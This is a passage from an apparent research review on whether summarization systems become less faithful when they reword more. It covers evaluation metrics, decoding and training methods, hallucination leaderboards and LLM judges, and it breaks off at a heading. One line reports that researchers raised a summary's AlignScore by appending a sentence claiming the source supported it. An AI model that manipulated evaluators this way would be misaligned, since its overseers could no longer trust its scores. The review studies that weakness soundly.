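XSum's summaries both reword heavily and add facts, so the five examples may have taught the models to do both. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the models copied with and without examples. A cleaner test would use examples that reword just as much but stay faithful.

The researchers did collect summaries of that kind, though not to use as examples. They hired six freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. For XSum, the writers received the full BBC article, including the opening sentence that the dataset removes. Nobody told them to paraphrase, but they paraphrased far more than Instruct Davinci did at the same length. Their summaries had a coverage of 0.81 and a density of 2.07, compared with 0.92 and 12.1 for the model's. In ten pairs the researchers examined by hand, the writers never copied a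 whole sentence, and they replaced or generalized the article's words much more often than the model did. Both the writers and the model often combined sentences.

Crowd workers gave a sample of 100 of the writers' summaries a faithfulness score of 0.93, against 0.98 for Instruct Davinci. With samples of this size, the difference could be chance. The comparison is also loose because the model's 0.98 comes from the shorter summaries in the earlier test, while its copying figures come from the 50-word ones. Still, a score of 0.93 at a density of about 2 is strong evidence that heavy rewording need not produce many errors. The rewording brought no clear gain in content. Six annotators compared the 50-word summaries, found the writers' version more informative in only 51.1% of cases, and liked the two about equally.

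Mismatched training summaries may explain part of the tradeoff that Ladhak and colleagues measured, because their models were trained on different examples. But Dreyer and colleagues also measured a tradeoff while keeping each model the same across settings, which mismatched summaries cannot explain.

### Writing what is familiar instead of what the article states

A language model chooses each word based partly on the text in front of it and partly on what usually followed similar words in its training data. When the model is in the middle of copying a long fragment, the article largely determines the next word. When the model begins a phrase of its own, several continuations are possible, and one that was common in the training data may be wrong.

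Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, describe an error by PEGASUS, which had been trained on texts written no later than 2019. Summarizing a 2021 CNN article about President Joe Biden's vaccination program, the model wrote that "Vice President Joe Biden" had signed executive orders, even though the article included his new title.

To see how often this happens, they collected BBC and CNN articles from 2020 to 2022 that involved a political office whose holder had changed. Two annotators checked each summary for a sample of 150 articles per outlet. Outdated information appeared in 39.8% of PEGASUS's summaries of BBC articles, but only 3.9% of those of CNN articles. They chose the articles to provoke this error, so the rates for ordinary news will be lower, but the tenfold difference between the outlets still needs an explanation.

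Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training summaries. They argue that a model trained on XSum had to produce facts that were not in the article, and so learned to rely on memory. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) gives an example it calls typical of XSum, in which a model has to produce an event name, UCI, that is missing from its input. But copying explains the difference equally well. A model trained on CNN/DailyMail usually copies a politician's title along with the name, so it has fewer chances to get the title wrong.

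Pre-training, the stage in which a model is trained on large amounts of general text, doesn't explain all of this. Cheang and colleagues also tested a network without pre-training, which had been trained only on articles and their summaries. It produced outdated information in 33.3% of the BBC summaries and 4.7% of the CNN ones, not far from PEGASUS's rates. Pre-training also made summaries more faithful overall. Maynez and colleagues found the same when they compared two versions of one network on XSum, where 26.9% of the pre-trained version's summaries were faithful, compared with 20.7% for the version without pre-training. General knowledge seems to help a model interpret the article, but also to make the model more likely to depart from it.

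Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, measured how much a model's memory affects its summaries by swapping names. They picked a name that appeared in both the article and its human summary, and that the pre-trained model could guess without reading the article. They then replaced it everywhere with another name of the same type. For example, Daniel Radcliffe might become Rupert Grint. A model that followed the article would give the new name about the same probability in the summary as the old one. For PEGASUS, the probability fell by 0.55 to 0.63 on XSum and by 0.24 to 0.30 on CNN/DailyMail, with larger falls for less likely names.

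Some of that fall is reasonable because the rest of the article still describes the original person. Song and colleagues also chose names they expected to be strongly memorized. But the larger fall on XSum fits the results of Cheang and colleagues, and Song and colleagues suggest that copying protects the CNN/DailyMail model.

Two changes to the training data reduced the effect. Removing factually inconsistent examples made the fall about 0.06 smaller on both datasets, which supports a modest link between such examples and reliance on memory. Adding articles with swapped names helped much more, cutting the fall from 0.73 to 0.13 on a harder set of swaps from XSum. This shows that a model can learn to follow the article even where it conflicts with memory. On ordinary articles, however, an automatic faithfulness score called QuestEval rose only from 32.9 to 33.3. Either such conflicts cause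 few of the errors in ordinary news summaries, or QuestEval is too crude to detect the improvement.

### Mistaking rewording for error

There is good reason to doubt automatic faithfulness scores here. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared the scores of two trained classifiers, FactCC and DAE, with human ratings of 16 systems on CNN/DailyMail. FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings but 0.59 with density, a measure of how much a summary copies from its source. For DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone matched the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC.

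This matters most when the systems being compared are all fairly good. For every pair of systems, the researchers checked whether each metric identified the one that people had rated as more faithful. They then repeated the test using only systems that people had rated above 4.5 out of 5 and that had a density below 30.

| Metric | Correct, all pairs | Correct, abstractive and faithful systems only |
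|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC-style classifier on a newer model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Tossing a coin would get 50% right, so on the systems that matter most, the classifiers did worse than guessing. (A density of 30 still allows very long copied passages, so "abstractive" is a generous description of some of them.)

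The last two rows come from an experiment by Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto. They trained a classifier to judge faithfulness while a second part of the program was trained to predict density from the classifier's internal representation of the text. They adjusted the classifier to make this prediction fail, so it had to rely on other signs of an unfaithful summary. Its accuracy on the harder comparison rose from 27.7% to 59.2%. The bias toward copied text is therefore not inevitable, though 59.2% is still a poor result.

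Pagnoni and colleagues tested the metrics on two datasets, controlling for the system and dataset each summary came from. Without this control, a metric could score well just by distinguishing systems that copy from systems that don't. FactCC's correlation with human judgement was 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.07 on XSum, and DAE's was 0.25 and 0.04. The drop is less clear in rank correlations, where FactCC falls from 0.33 to 0.25 and DAE rises slightly from 0.24 to 0.28. The question-answering method of Durmus and colleagues, which had correlated with human judgement in their own tests, showed essentially no correlation on either dataset.

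Newer metrics have some of the same problems. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small classifier to predict human faithfulness labels from surface features alone, such as the number of word pairs and names a summary shares with its source. They used it to sort summaries into easy cases, which it labeled correctly, and hard cases, which it did not. All six metrics they tested did worse on the hard cases. Part of that drop may come from errors in the human labels, since mislabeled summaries would tend to end up among the hard cases, but their other tests do not have this problem.

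In one test, Ramprasad and Wallace compared how scores changed when people corrected a summary's errors and when GPT-4 reworded a summary in ways intended to preserve its meaning. Some metrics changed more after the rewording than after the corrections. Two of them, UniEval and MiniCheck, often gave a summary a lower score when GPT-4 rephrased a statement using a negation, even though the meaning stayed the same. QuestEval, the metric that Song and colleagues relied on, did not meaningfully improve when people fixed real errors, so the lack of change in their experiment is weak evidence. Metrics can also be manipulated deliberately. A summary about the PlayStation 4 scored 0.33 on a metric called AlignScore, and 0.76 after Ramprasad and Wallace added a sentence saying that the document supported the summary.

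GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, was the most robust judge in these tests. It consistently preferred corrected summaries and reacted little to harmless rewording. Its weakness was that, like summarizers, it sometimes relied on memory rather than the source. It rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate, and in 3.1% of cases when the source contained false claims and the unsupported summary was true. Even the higher rate is small, and it has no obvious connection to how much a summary copies.

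None of this directly affects the main experiments on the tradeoff, because people judged the summaries in them. But people also find reworded text harder to judge. Cheang and colleagues' annotators gave matching labels for 68% to 72% of BBC articles and for 76% to 85% of CNN articles, whose summaries reworded less. Durmus and colleagues' workers also agreed less on more heavily reworded summaries. Careful procedures help. Pagnoni and colleagues trained and tested their workers and had them judge one sentence at a time, and on average 91% agreed with the majority on whether a sentence was faithful.

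Disagreement among workers can exaggerate the tradeoff, or even make one appear where none exists, if they misjudge reworded summaries more often than copied ones. If they misjudge both equally often, their mistakes make a real difference look smaller. Suppose that 95% of summaries of both kinds are faithful, and that workers misjudge 5% of the copied ones and 20% of the reworded ones. They would then report 90.5% of the copied summaries and 77% of the reworded ones as faithful, a gap of 13.5 points even though both kinds are equally faithful.

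The freelance writers' summaries give a rough idea of how large this problem is. They reworded heavily, and crowd workers still gave them a score of 0.93, so wrong rejections can have lowered their score by at most 7 points. The gap between the Gigaword models with the least and the most copying was much larger, at 17 points, as was the 18-point drop in the CNN/DailyMail model's score when the reward for copying was replaced with a strong penalty. Misjudgement may well explain some of each gap, but probably not most of it. It could explain all of either gap only if the workers in those studies were much less careful, or if a machine's paraphrases are much harder to judge than a professional writer's.

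### What better data, models and metrics would change

Errors that systems learn from mismatched summaries should largely disappear with better training data. Instruct Davinci reached 0.97 on XSum without being shown any of XSum's summaries. But it also copied a great deal, at least in its 50-word summaries, so this score doesn't show how faithful it would be if it reworded as much as the freelance writers did. Better metrics would stop automatic scores from penalising rewording, and better-trained annotators would reduce whatever part of the human-judged gap comes from misjudgement.

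Combining facts incorrectly and relying on memory are problems of skill. Training on swapped names can greatly reduce reliance on memory, and newer models make fewer errors in general. But a short summary of a long text usually has to combine facts from different places, whoever writes it and whatever words they use, so the risk of combining them incorrectly will remain.

A sentence copied whole from the source is faithful even if the system is weak, as long as its pronouns still refer to the right people, whereas a reworded sentence is faithful only if the system got the meaning right. Rewording is therefore better described as an opportunity for error than as a cause of it, and how often errors follow depends on the writer. Workers gave PEGASUS a faithfulness score of 0.57 on XSum, but gave professional writers who also reworded heavily a score of 0.93.

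## Can a system be both more faithful and more abstractive?

Researchers have proposed many methods to make summarization systems more faithful. Ladhak and colleagues pointed out that such a method may only make a system copy more of the source text, and that nobody can tell unless the study reports how much the summaries copy. In a talk on the same work, *Disentangling Faithfulness and Extractiveness in Abstractive Summarization*, He He contrasted copying more words with "truly better understanding of the document".

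### Effective faithfulness

To separate the two, Ladhak and colleagues compare each system with the trade-off curve from their four BART models. A system's effective faithfulness is its distance above or below that curve:

effective faithfulness = the system's faithfulness − the curve's faithfulness at the same coverage

Take the BART model trained in the ordinary way on all of Gigaword. Its coverage was 76.12% and its faithfulness 83.33%. The nearest points on the curve are a model with a coverage of 73.64% and a faithfulness of 86.67%, and one with 86.94% and 89.17%. A straight line between them gives:

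curve at 76.12 = 86.67 + (76.12 − 73.64) / (86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) = 87.14

The ordinary model's effective faithfulness is therefore 83.33 − 87.14, or about −3.8 points.

A real system could reach any point on that line by mixing the summaries of two models. For example, it would get a coverage of about 76% by using the summary from the model that copies most for a random 19% of texts and the summary from the next model for the rest. A system below the line does worse than such a mixture, which involves no attempt to improve faithfulness.

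One weakness is that the curve uses coverage, which ignores the length of the copied fragments. A system that copied the same share of words in longer runs would probably make fewer errors, and its effective faithfulness would then appear to improve. This matters little for eight-word headlines but could matter a lot for longer summaries.

### Leaving out doubtful training material

Ladhak and colleagues tested two existing methods that try to stop a model from learning to add facts.

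Loss Truncation, by Kang and Hashimoto, drops the whole examples with the highest loss during training. An example's loss is high when the model gives the human summary a low probability. Facts that are missing from the source are hard to predict, so summaries containing them tend to have a high loss. But unusual wording is hard to predict too, so the method probably also drops some summaries that are faithful and heavily reworded.

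During training, Goyal and Durrett's method instead skips only the individual words in a human summary that the DAE classifier labels as unsupported, so the model still learns from the rest. Because DAE favors copied text, it may also reject some good rewording.

Each cell in the next table gives coverage followed by faithfulness. Ladhak and colleagues plot the curve but do not report distances from it, so the effective faithfulness figures here are straight-line interpolations from their data. The WikiHow calculation swaps back the two columns that were misprinted in the curve's data.

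| System | Gigaword | Effective faithfulness | WikiHow | Effective faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1 / 83.3 | −3.8 | 82.8 / 86.9 | −1.2 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 / 87.2 | −0.6 | 84.9 / 87.8 | −0.9 |
| DAE training | 78.2 / 86.3 | −1.2 | 84.2 / 88.8 | +0.3 |

Both methods made BART more faithful on both datasets, but also made it copy more. Only DAE training on WikiHow ended up above the curve, and only slightly. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the improvements come mainly from extra copying.

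The Gigaword figures support a weaker conclusion. Loss Truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points, which corresponds to only about 0.6 points of faithfulness on that part of the curve, yet faithfulness rose by 3.8. Most of that gain moved the model from below the curve nearly up to it. The extra copying therefore does not explain all of the improvement over ordinary training. The comparison does show that neither method clearly beat a BART model trained on a suitable quarter of the data, which is a much simpler remedy. With 200 summaries per system, all the distances in the table are also small enough to be due to chance.

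### Choosing among several summaries

If different models fail on different texts, a system could improve by picking the best summary for each text. Ladhak and colleagues first measured how much a perfect choice could achieve. For each of the 200 test texts, they used the human judgements already collected for the curve to pick the most faithful of the four models' summaries, breaking ties in favour of the one that reworded the text most.

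On Gigaword, the chosen summaries were 98.0% faithful with a coverage of 63.6%, while ordinary BART's were 83.3% faithful with a coverage of 76.1%. On WikiHow, the chosen summaries were 98.6% faithful with a coverage of 72.6%. These results are about 17 points above the curve on Gigaword and 15 points above it on WikiHow, far more than any automatic method in the study achieved.

Researchers call this kind of test an oracle because it uses answers that a working system would not have. Nobody could deploy it, since people would have to judge four summaries of every text before the system could choose one. The 98% is also inflated, because the same judgements both select the summaries and score them. If annotators wrongly accept one of the four, the oracle may choose it, and it will count as a success. The result is therefore an upper bound on what any method could gain by choosing among these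 four candidates, though a better model could write better ones.

A high figure is also unsurprising. The four models were faithful on between 72% and 89% of texts, so if their failures were unrelated, all four would fail on fewer than one text in a thousand. The oracle is useful because it shows that a faithful and fairly abstractive summary usually existed already, and that the hard part was recognizing it.

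Ladhak and colleagues then built a selector to do this without human help at the time of use:

1. The four models each write a summary.
2. A version of the FactCC classifier, trained further on the human judgements, gives each summary a faithfulness score.
3. The selector rejects summaries that score below a cut-off.
4. It picks the most abstractive summary that remains.

To avoid testing the classifier on its own training data, they divided the texts into ten parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. They needed the extra training because the original FactCC did not work well on these datasets.

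The cut-off controls how strict the selector is. The main version uses a cut-off chosen to best separate faithful from unfaithful summaries. The stricter versions put more weight on avoiding unfaithful summaries, even if that means rejecting good ones.

| Choice made by | Gigaword | Effective faithfulness | WikiHow | Effective faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements (oracle) | 63.6 / 98.0 | +16.9 | 72.6 / 98.6 | +15.0 |
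| Selector, main version | 64.6 / 84.2 | +2.5 | 78.7 / 87.8 | +1.2 |
| Selector, stricter | 68.4 / 86.0 | +2.2 | 78.7 / 87.8 | +1.2 |
| Selector, strictest | 79.9 / 88.0 | +0.1 | 84.7 / 89.2 | +0.5 |

On Gigaword, the main version copied much less than ordinary BART, with coverage 11.5 points lower, and was 0.8 points more faithful. The stricter version is a better example of improving both at once, with coverage 7.7 points lower and faithfulness 2.7 points higher. For an article about staying hydrated during a bowel illness, ordinary BART wrote "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated." The selector chose a summary with "fluids" instead of "water". "Fluids" is a new word and arguably a better one, since the article also recommends drinks such as Gatorade.

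These gains are modest. The main version achieved about 15% of the oracle's advantage over the Gigaword curve, and an advantage of 2.5 points on 200 texts could be chance. The selector was on or above the curve at every cut-off in the table on both datasets, which is mildly encouraging, but the versions choose from the same summaries, so they are not independent tests. The selector also requires four models and human judgements of several hundred summaries of the same kind.

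### Checking where a sentence is heading

A selector can only choose among finished summaries. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, instead check for errors while the model is still writing. Their method, called lookahead, adds a step to ordinary decoding. Before adding a word, the program takes the five most probable candidates and completes the summary from each one. It then scores how well each completed summary matches the source, and adds that score to the model's own preference:

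score = log(probability of the summary so far) + w × faithfulness score of the completed summary

The weight w sets how much the second part counts. In one example, the model gives "World" a higher probability than "British" as the next word, but a summary that continues from "World" ends up with an unsupported fact. Continuing from "British" leads to a faithful summary, so the program chooses "British".

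Wan and colleagues had people judge 200 summaries per method on each dataset. The table shows the percentage of summaries without any factual error, and all of these summaries came from BART models.

| Decoding method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling among probable words | 32.0 | 81.5 |
| Most probable word at each step | 45.0 | 92.5 |
| Beam search, which keeps ten partial summaries | 43.5 | 98.0 |
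| Beam search, then picking the best by automatic metrics | 49.5 | 98.5 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5 | 98.5 |

Wan and colleagues also measure copying, using the abstractiveness score MINT. On XSum, lookahead raised the share of error-free summaries from 43.5% to 56.5%, a relative increase of 29.9%, while MINT fell by 7.3%. They note that the first change is four times the second. That ratio means little, because the two measures use different scales and there is no reason to treat a 1% change in one as equal to a 1% change in the other.

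Dreyer and colleagues also used a BART model trained on XSum, so their experiment allows a more useful comparison. In their test, a reward for copying lowered MINT by about 6 points and raised faithfulness by about 6. If the summaries in the lookahead study also started from a MINT score of about 81, a 7.3% drop would be about 6 points, and that much extra copying should raise faithfulness by about 6 points. Lookahead raised it by 13, while even the strongest reward for copying raised it by only about 8. This calculation is rough because the two studies used different articles and workers, and the surplus of about 7 points could be partly chance. But it suggests that around half of lookahead's improvement came from something other than copying.

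Wan and colleagues found that people judged lookahead summaries more informative than those from ordinary beam search, so the summaries did not become more faithful by leaving out important content. They asked people to choose the most and least informative of five summaries, then scored each method by subtracting its percentage of "least" choices from its percentage of "most" choices. Lookahead scored 17.7 on XSum and 31.0 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 1.8 and 8.5 for beam search.

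They also rewarded abstractiveness directly, using a score weighted 0.75 for faithfulness and 0.25 for MINT. On XSum, this recovered some of the lost abstractiveness but slightly reduced faithfulness. Users still had to trade one for the other, but they could choose from better combinations of the two.

The main drawback of lookahead is that it is slow. Writing one XSum summary took 3 seconds with lookahead and 0.39 seconds with the simplest decoding. Training a second model to imitate the lookahead summaries cut the time to 0.49 seconds and kept part of the benefit. DAE flagged errors in 65% of the summaries from the simplest decoding, 58% of those from the imitating model, and 53% of those from the lookahead version it learned from. *BLooP* notes that the number of steps grows with the square of the summary's length, and calls the method infeasible for models with billions of parameters.

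### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods work with larger models, but most of the studies do not report enough to calculate effective faithfulness.

*BLooP* is an exception in that it reports copying, which it increases on purpose. At each step, it adds a fixed bonus to any word that, together with the previous word, forms a pair found in the source. For Google's Gemma 2 model on CNN/DailyMail, the share of steps at which the previous word also occurred in the article rose from 78% to 90%. People compared 50 pairs of summaries by Meta's Llama 3.1 and found the *BLooP* version more faithful in nine, less faithful in four and equal in the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. *BLooP* also reports no trade-off curve, so even a firm improvement might be no more than the extra copying alone would produce.

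Span-level fine-tuning penalizes a model only for the words it got wrong. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarize news articles and chat conversations, and had GPT-4o mark the unsupported words. In one conversation, Robert offers to pick up balloons and asks Pam to text him the address of the store. A model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert would help "by providing the address of the store". Span-level training penalizes the model for that phrase but not for the rest of the sentence.

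They compared three ways of using the marked words. Two of them change the model's training loss, where p is the probability that the model gives to a marked word:

- Gradient ascent adds log(p) to the loss. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes p down, and the incentive keeps growing as p approaches zero.
- Unlikelihood training adds −log(1 − p). This is large when the model is confident in the bad word, at 2.3 for p = 0.9, but nearly vanishes when p is small, at 0.1 for p = 0.1.
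- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then moves the original model's internal weights toward the first copy and away from the second.

The difference between the first two formulas probably explains why gradient ascent worked only with a very small weight on the marked words. Larger weights could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text, whereas unlikelihood training remained stable. With Llama 3.1 on XSum, unlikelihood training raised the faithfulness score from 4.59 to 4.70 out of 5. Huang and colleagues do not report how much the summaries copy from the source, and they used no human judges. GPT-4o both marked the training errors and gave the final scores, so the models may partly have learned to score well with GPT-4o.

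Two studies use preference training, which shows a model two summaries of the same text and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) pair nearly identical summaries so the model learns from factual differences rather than style. They use two automatic metrics to choose the better summary and discard the pair if the metrics disagree, which happened in 27% to 37% of cases. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) start from a good summary and create the worse one by replacing names and other details with false ones and rewriting some sentences with unsupported content.

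| Study | Model and data | Faithfulness before and after | Judge | Copying reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | BART, XSum | 61.9 → 86.6 | AlignScore | No |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 3.2, XSum | 86.1 → 88.7 | AlignScore | No |
| Lakara and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 72 → 77 | GPT-4o | Not in the main results |
| Lakara and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 95 → 96 | GPT-4o | Not in the main results |

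The gain of almost 25 points for BART is the largest in any of these studies and the hardest to interpret. One of the two metrics used to pick the better summaries compares each summary sentence with the most similar sentence in the source. An exact copy gets the highest score, so training on this metric could easily teach a model to copy. The gain was measured with AlignScore, which Ramprasad and Wallace manipulated by adding a single sentence.

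Omission is another possible explanation. Ye and colleagues asked a version of ChatGPT to compare the new summaries with those from before the preference training. It preferred the new ones in 51% of cases for BART on XSum, but in only 39% to 47% for the other combinations of model and dataset. The main reason it gave was that the older summaries had more detail, and the researchers agree that the new ones reduce the risk of error partly by saying less. A system's summaries can therefore become more faithful without the system copying more or understanding the source better, and coverage would not reveal this.

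Lakara and colleagues guard against this by averaging faithfulness with a score for completeness, because they found that shorter summaries tend to score as more faithful. The completeness scores mostly held steady or rose, which makes omission an unlikely explanation for their gains. But those gains shrink as the models grow, and for the two larger models, ordinary training on good summaries raised faithfulness just as much.

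Studies could easily report how much their summaries copy. *SCURank* (2026) reports two measures of copying, coverage and density, for small models trained on summaries by larger ones. A small model trained on summaries from nine large models wrote more abstractive summaries than it did when trained on its standard data, but it still copied more than the large models or humans did. If the preference-training and span-level studies reported the same two measures, along with a trade-off curve for their own models, readers could tell how much of each gain in faithfulness came from copying.

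## Does the tradeoff hold for current language models?

Most experiments on the tradeoff used systems built before 2022, which much stronger language models have since replaced. Public rankings measure how often current models add unsupported content, but there is far less evidence on whether they add more of it when they reword more. That evidence suggests that making a model copy more still reduces its errors, though the fullest experiment concerns question answering and relies on automatic judges.

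### How often current models add unsupported content

The largest of these comparisons comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. In November 2025 it replaced the 1,000 texts used for its "hallucination leaderboard" with more than 7,700 new ones. The new texts are up to 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and come from fields such as law, medicine, finance and sports. Vectara classifies about half of them as high-complexity, such as a passage from the reference manual for a computer chip. Vectara does not publish the texts, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on them.

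Each model receives a text and instructions to summarize it in at most 20% of its length, using only the information given and without inferring anything. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals do not count against a model, so Vectara also reports how many of the texts each model summarized.

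Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger Google model that was newly released at the time, had a rate of 13.6%. With this many texts, the standard error of the higher figure is about 0.4 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Like Gemini 3 Pro, these are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Rates were generally higher for longer texts and for complex ones. Newer models have since replaced many of those on the list, so the figures describe the end of 2025.

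The leaderboard reports the average length of each model's summaries but not how much they copy, so it cannot show whether rewording explains these differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite may have interpreted the texts more accurately, copied more of their wording, or made fewer claims. The reasoning models may have reworded more, or added inferences that were against the instructions. HHEM could also contribute to the differences if, like other trained classifiers, it is biased towards copied text.

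The difficulty of the texts could even hide a tradeoff. In an experiment described below, Long and colleagues found that models copied more when answering biomedical questions than everyday ones, and they suggest that technical terms are hard to paraphrase without losing precision. Models may well also copy more when they summarize technical texts, on which Vectara found more errors. Copying and errors would then rise together across texts, even if copying prevented errors within each text.

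### How far the judges can be trusted

Vectara's researchers have themselves tried to improve on detectors of this kind. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, which uses a large language model as the judge, to address the limitations of existing methods. To help the model detect errors, FaithJudge shows it examples of hallucinations that people have marked, including errors in other models' summaries of the same source. Someone must first label several summaries of every text, so the method suits a fixed benchmark better than new documents.

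FaithJudge's ranking covers question answering and the description of data tables as well as summarization. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.1%. The reasoning models do fairly well, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.7% and DeepSeek-R1 at 9.8%, both lower than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The texts, tasks and models differ from those on the renewed leaderboard, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. Still, these results are a reason not to conclude from Vectara's figures that reasoning in itself makes summaries less faithful.

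Even two strong models can disagree sharply as judges. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same 1,000 summaries from a small model trained to imitate larger ones. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25.5%. Five annotators then reviewed 100 cases on which the judges disagreed, without knowing which judge had given which verdict. They agreed with Claude in 84% of cases and with GPT-5.2 in 38%. These add up to more than 100%, so the annotators must sometimes have accepted both verdicts. GPT-5.2 had given high marks even to summaries with small factual errors.

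If the choice of judge can move an error rate from zero to a quarter, a gap of a few points between two models on a leaderboard means little until a different judge confirms it. Current models do make errors, though. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* includes a case study in which versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi each wrote an abstract for the paper itself, given its full text. The paper was unpublished when the models were trained, so none could have memorized the real abstract. The researchers checked every claim against the text and found errors.

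### How much current models reword

Current models appear to reword a great deal, whereas many older systems mostly copied, so a tradeoff could matter in practice. *SCURank* reports an average coverage of 0.83 and an average density of 2.70 for summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles by large language models. Dividing density by coverage gives the length of the fragment to which a typical copied word belongs, which is about 3.3 words for these summaries. The same calculation gives about 13 words for the GPT-3 model that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2023, and about 2.6 for the freelance writers they hired.

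These comparisons are loose because the articles and summary lengths differ, but a drop from 13 words to about 3 is too large for those differences to explain fully. Large models now seem to reword news almost as heavily as professional writers do, without being asked. Any faithfulness they achieve on such articles does not come from copying long passages.

### Making a model copy more

Long and colleagues conducted the most detailed test of copying with recent models. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. The answer should be faithful to the passages, just as a summary should be faithful to its source.

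Long and colleagues began with RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which annotators marked the unsupported words. It includes 839 questions, each answered by six models. They compared the coverage and density of each model's answers with its rate of marked errors. The models that copied more made fewer errors.

This inverse relation is only weak evidence of a tradeoff. It comes from six models that differ in much besides copying, and those that copy more may also be better at following instructions. Part of the relation also comes from how coverage is measured. Invented words usually don't appear in the source, so if a model copies 90 words and then adds ten invented ones, coverage can fall from 1 to 0.9 even though the model hasn't paraphrased anything.

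The experiments that followed are more informative, since they compare answers by the same model under different instructions. Long and colleagues tried three ways to increase copying:

- Reordered sentences: the model picks the source sentences that bear on the question and puts them in a sensible order, adding nothing.
- Linked sentences: the model does the same but writes short transitions between the copied sentences.
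- Write and review: the model drafts an answer, a reviewer comments on its copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency, and the model revises until the answer copies enough or the attempts run out.

They compared these with an ordinary answer from the passages and with a reworded answer that cites them. The questions came from RAGTruth, PubMedQA (a biomedical collection), and FaithEval, whose passages contain deliberately false information.

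The table gives results for the two largest of the four models tested, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The faithfulness score is the average of two automatic metrics, MiniCheck and AlignScore. The judge's rating comes from another language model, Qwen3-32B, which compared answers in pairs for two kinds of hallucination. It works like a chess rating, with an average of 1500, and a higher rating means the answers were judged less prone to hallucination.

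| Method | DeepSeek-V3: faithfulness | DeepSeek-V3: judge's rating | Qwen2.5-72B: faithfulness | Qwen2.5-72B: judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 71.9 | 1477 | 72.5 | 1502 |
| Reworded answer with citations | 74.6 | 1477 | 81.6 | 1443 |
| Reordered sentences | 91.0 | 1573 | 91.7 | 1557 |
| Linked sentences | 80.5 | 1390 | 86.8 | 1449 |
| Write and review | 88.9 | 1583 | 90.5 | 1550 |

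The comparison between ordinary answers and reordered sentences is the simplest. Copying whole sentences raised the faithfulness score by 19 points for both models. The judge also preferred the copied answers, but less strongly than those 19 points might suggest. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a method that is d points ahead should win this share of comparisons:

share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

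Reordered sentences were rated 96 points higher than ordinary answers for DeepSeek-V3 and 55 points higher for Qwen2.5-72B. They should therefore win about 63% and 58% of comparisons, respectively, against 50% if the two were rated equally.

The automatic scores are also hard to interpret. If an answer contains only source sentences, each sentence should be almost perfectly faithful. Yet on RAGTruth, DeepSeek-V3's reordered sentences scored only 75.5 with MiniCheck, compared with 92.9 with AlignScore. Either the model did not copy as exactly as instructed, or MiniCheck rejected many sentences that appear in the source. Both metrics are also trained classifiers, so some of the measured gain from copying may reflect a bias towards copied text.

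The metrics scored linked sentences as more faithful than ordinary answers for all four models, but the judge rated them worse for three of the four. On what Long and colleagues call causal hallucinations, linked sentences had the lowest rating of the five methods in eight of nine cases, across the three larger models and three sets of questions. This is probably because transitions such as "as a result" introduce connections between sentences that are not made in the source. These transitions add only a few new words, so they would barely change a measure of copying.

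Write-and-review answers did about as well with the judge as reordered sentences, and GPT-2, an old language model used as a rough test of fluency, predicted their text better. Of the three copying methods, write-and-review also gave the answers most relevant to the questions. It is less clear that copying caused the improvement. The reviewer criticized unfaithful statements directly, so the answers might have improved just as much without any mention of copying. A comparison with ordinary answers reviewed only for faithfulness would have settled this.

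On the whole, comparisons within one model suggest that copying still helps, at least when the copied sentences make sense on their own. This evidence applies only partly to summaries, because a few well-chosen sentences can answer a question, but a summary has to cover the whole source.

### Training a model to copy

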